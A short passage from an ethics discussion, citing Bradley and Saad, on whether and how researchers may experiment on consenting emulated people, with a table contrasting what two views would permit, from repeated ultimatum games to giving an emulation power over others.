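Living people volunteer for unpleasant experiments, and it would be odd to deny emulated people the same choice out of respect for them. A copy might care about AI safety, enjoy the work or want the pay. On this view, researchers may do to a willing emulation roughly what they may do to a willing human, plus some things that are safe only with a backup. Bradley and Saad would also ask whether it was right to create the emulated person and whether someone in that position could agree freely.

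The two opposing views would permit very different experiments:

| Experiment | If emulations feel nothing | If emulated people can volunteer |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated ultimatum games | Acceptable | Acceptable if she agrees |
| A thousand runs of her brother's insult | Acceptable | Acceptable if she agrees to the number of runs and the resets |
| A year as a treasurer who thinks she is a living person | Acceptable | Only if she agreed to the deception and can go on living afterwards |
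| An edit that removes her wish to refuse | Acceptable | Ruled out |
| A tyrant with power over unwilling emulated people | Acceptable | Ruled out |
| Publishing a living woman's secrets from her copy's logs | Ruled out without the woman's permission | Ruled out without permission from both |

Researchers who accept the second view might still be able to study tyranny. They could give an emulated volunteer power over characters played by much simpler software, which probably couldn't suffer, so only she would be at risk. They could ask her beforehand to accept that some of the people she met might not be real. But if she guessed which characters were software, her cruelty towards them would be weak evidence of how she would treat people.
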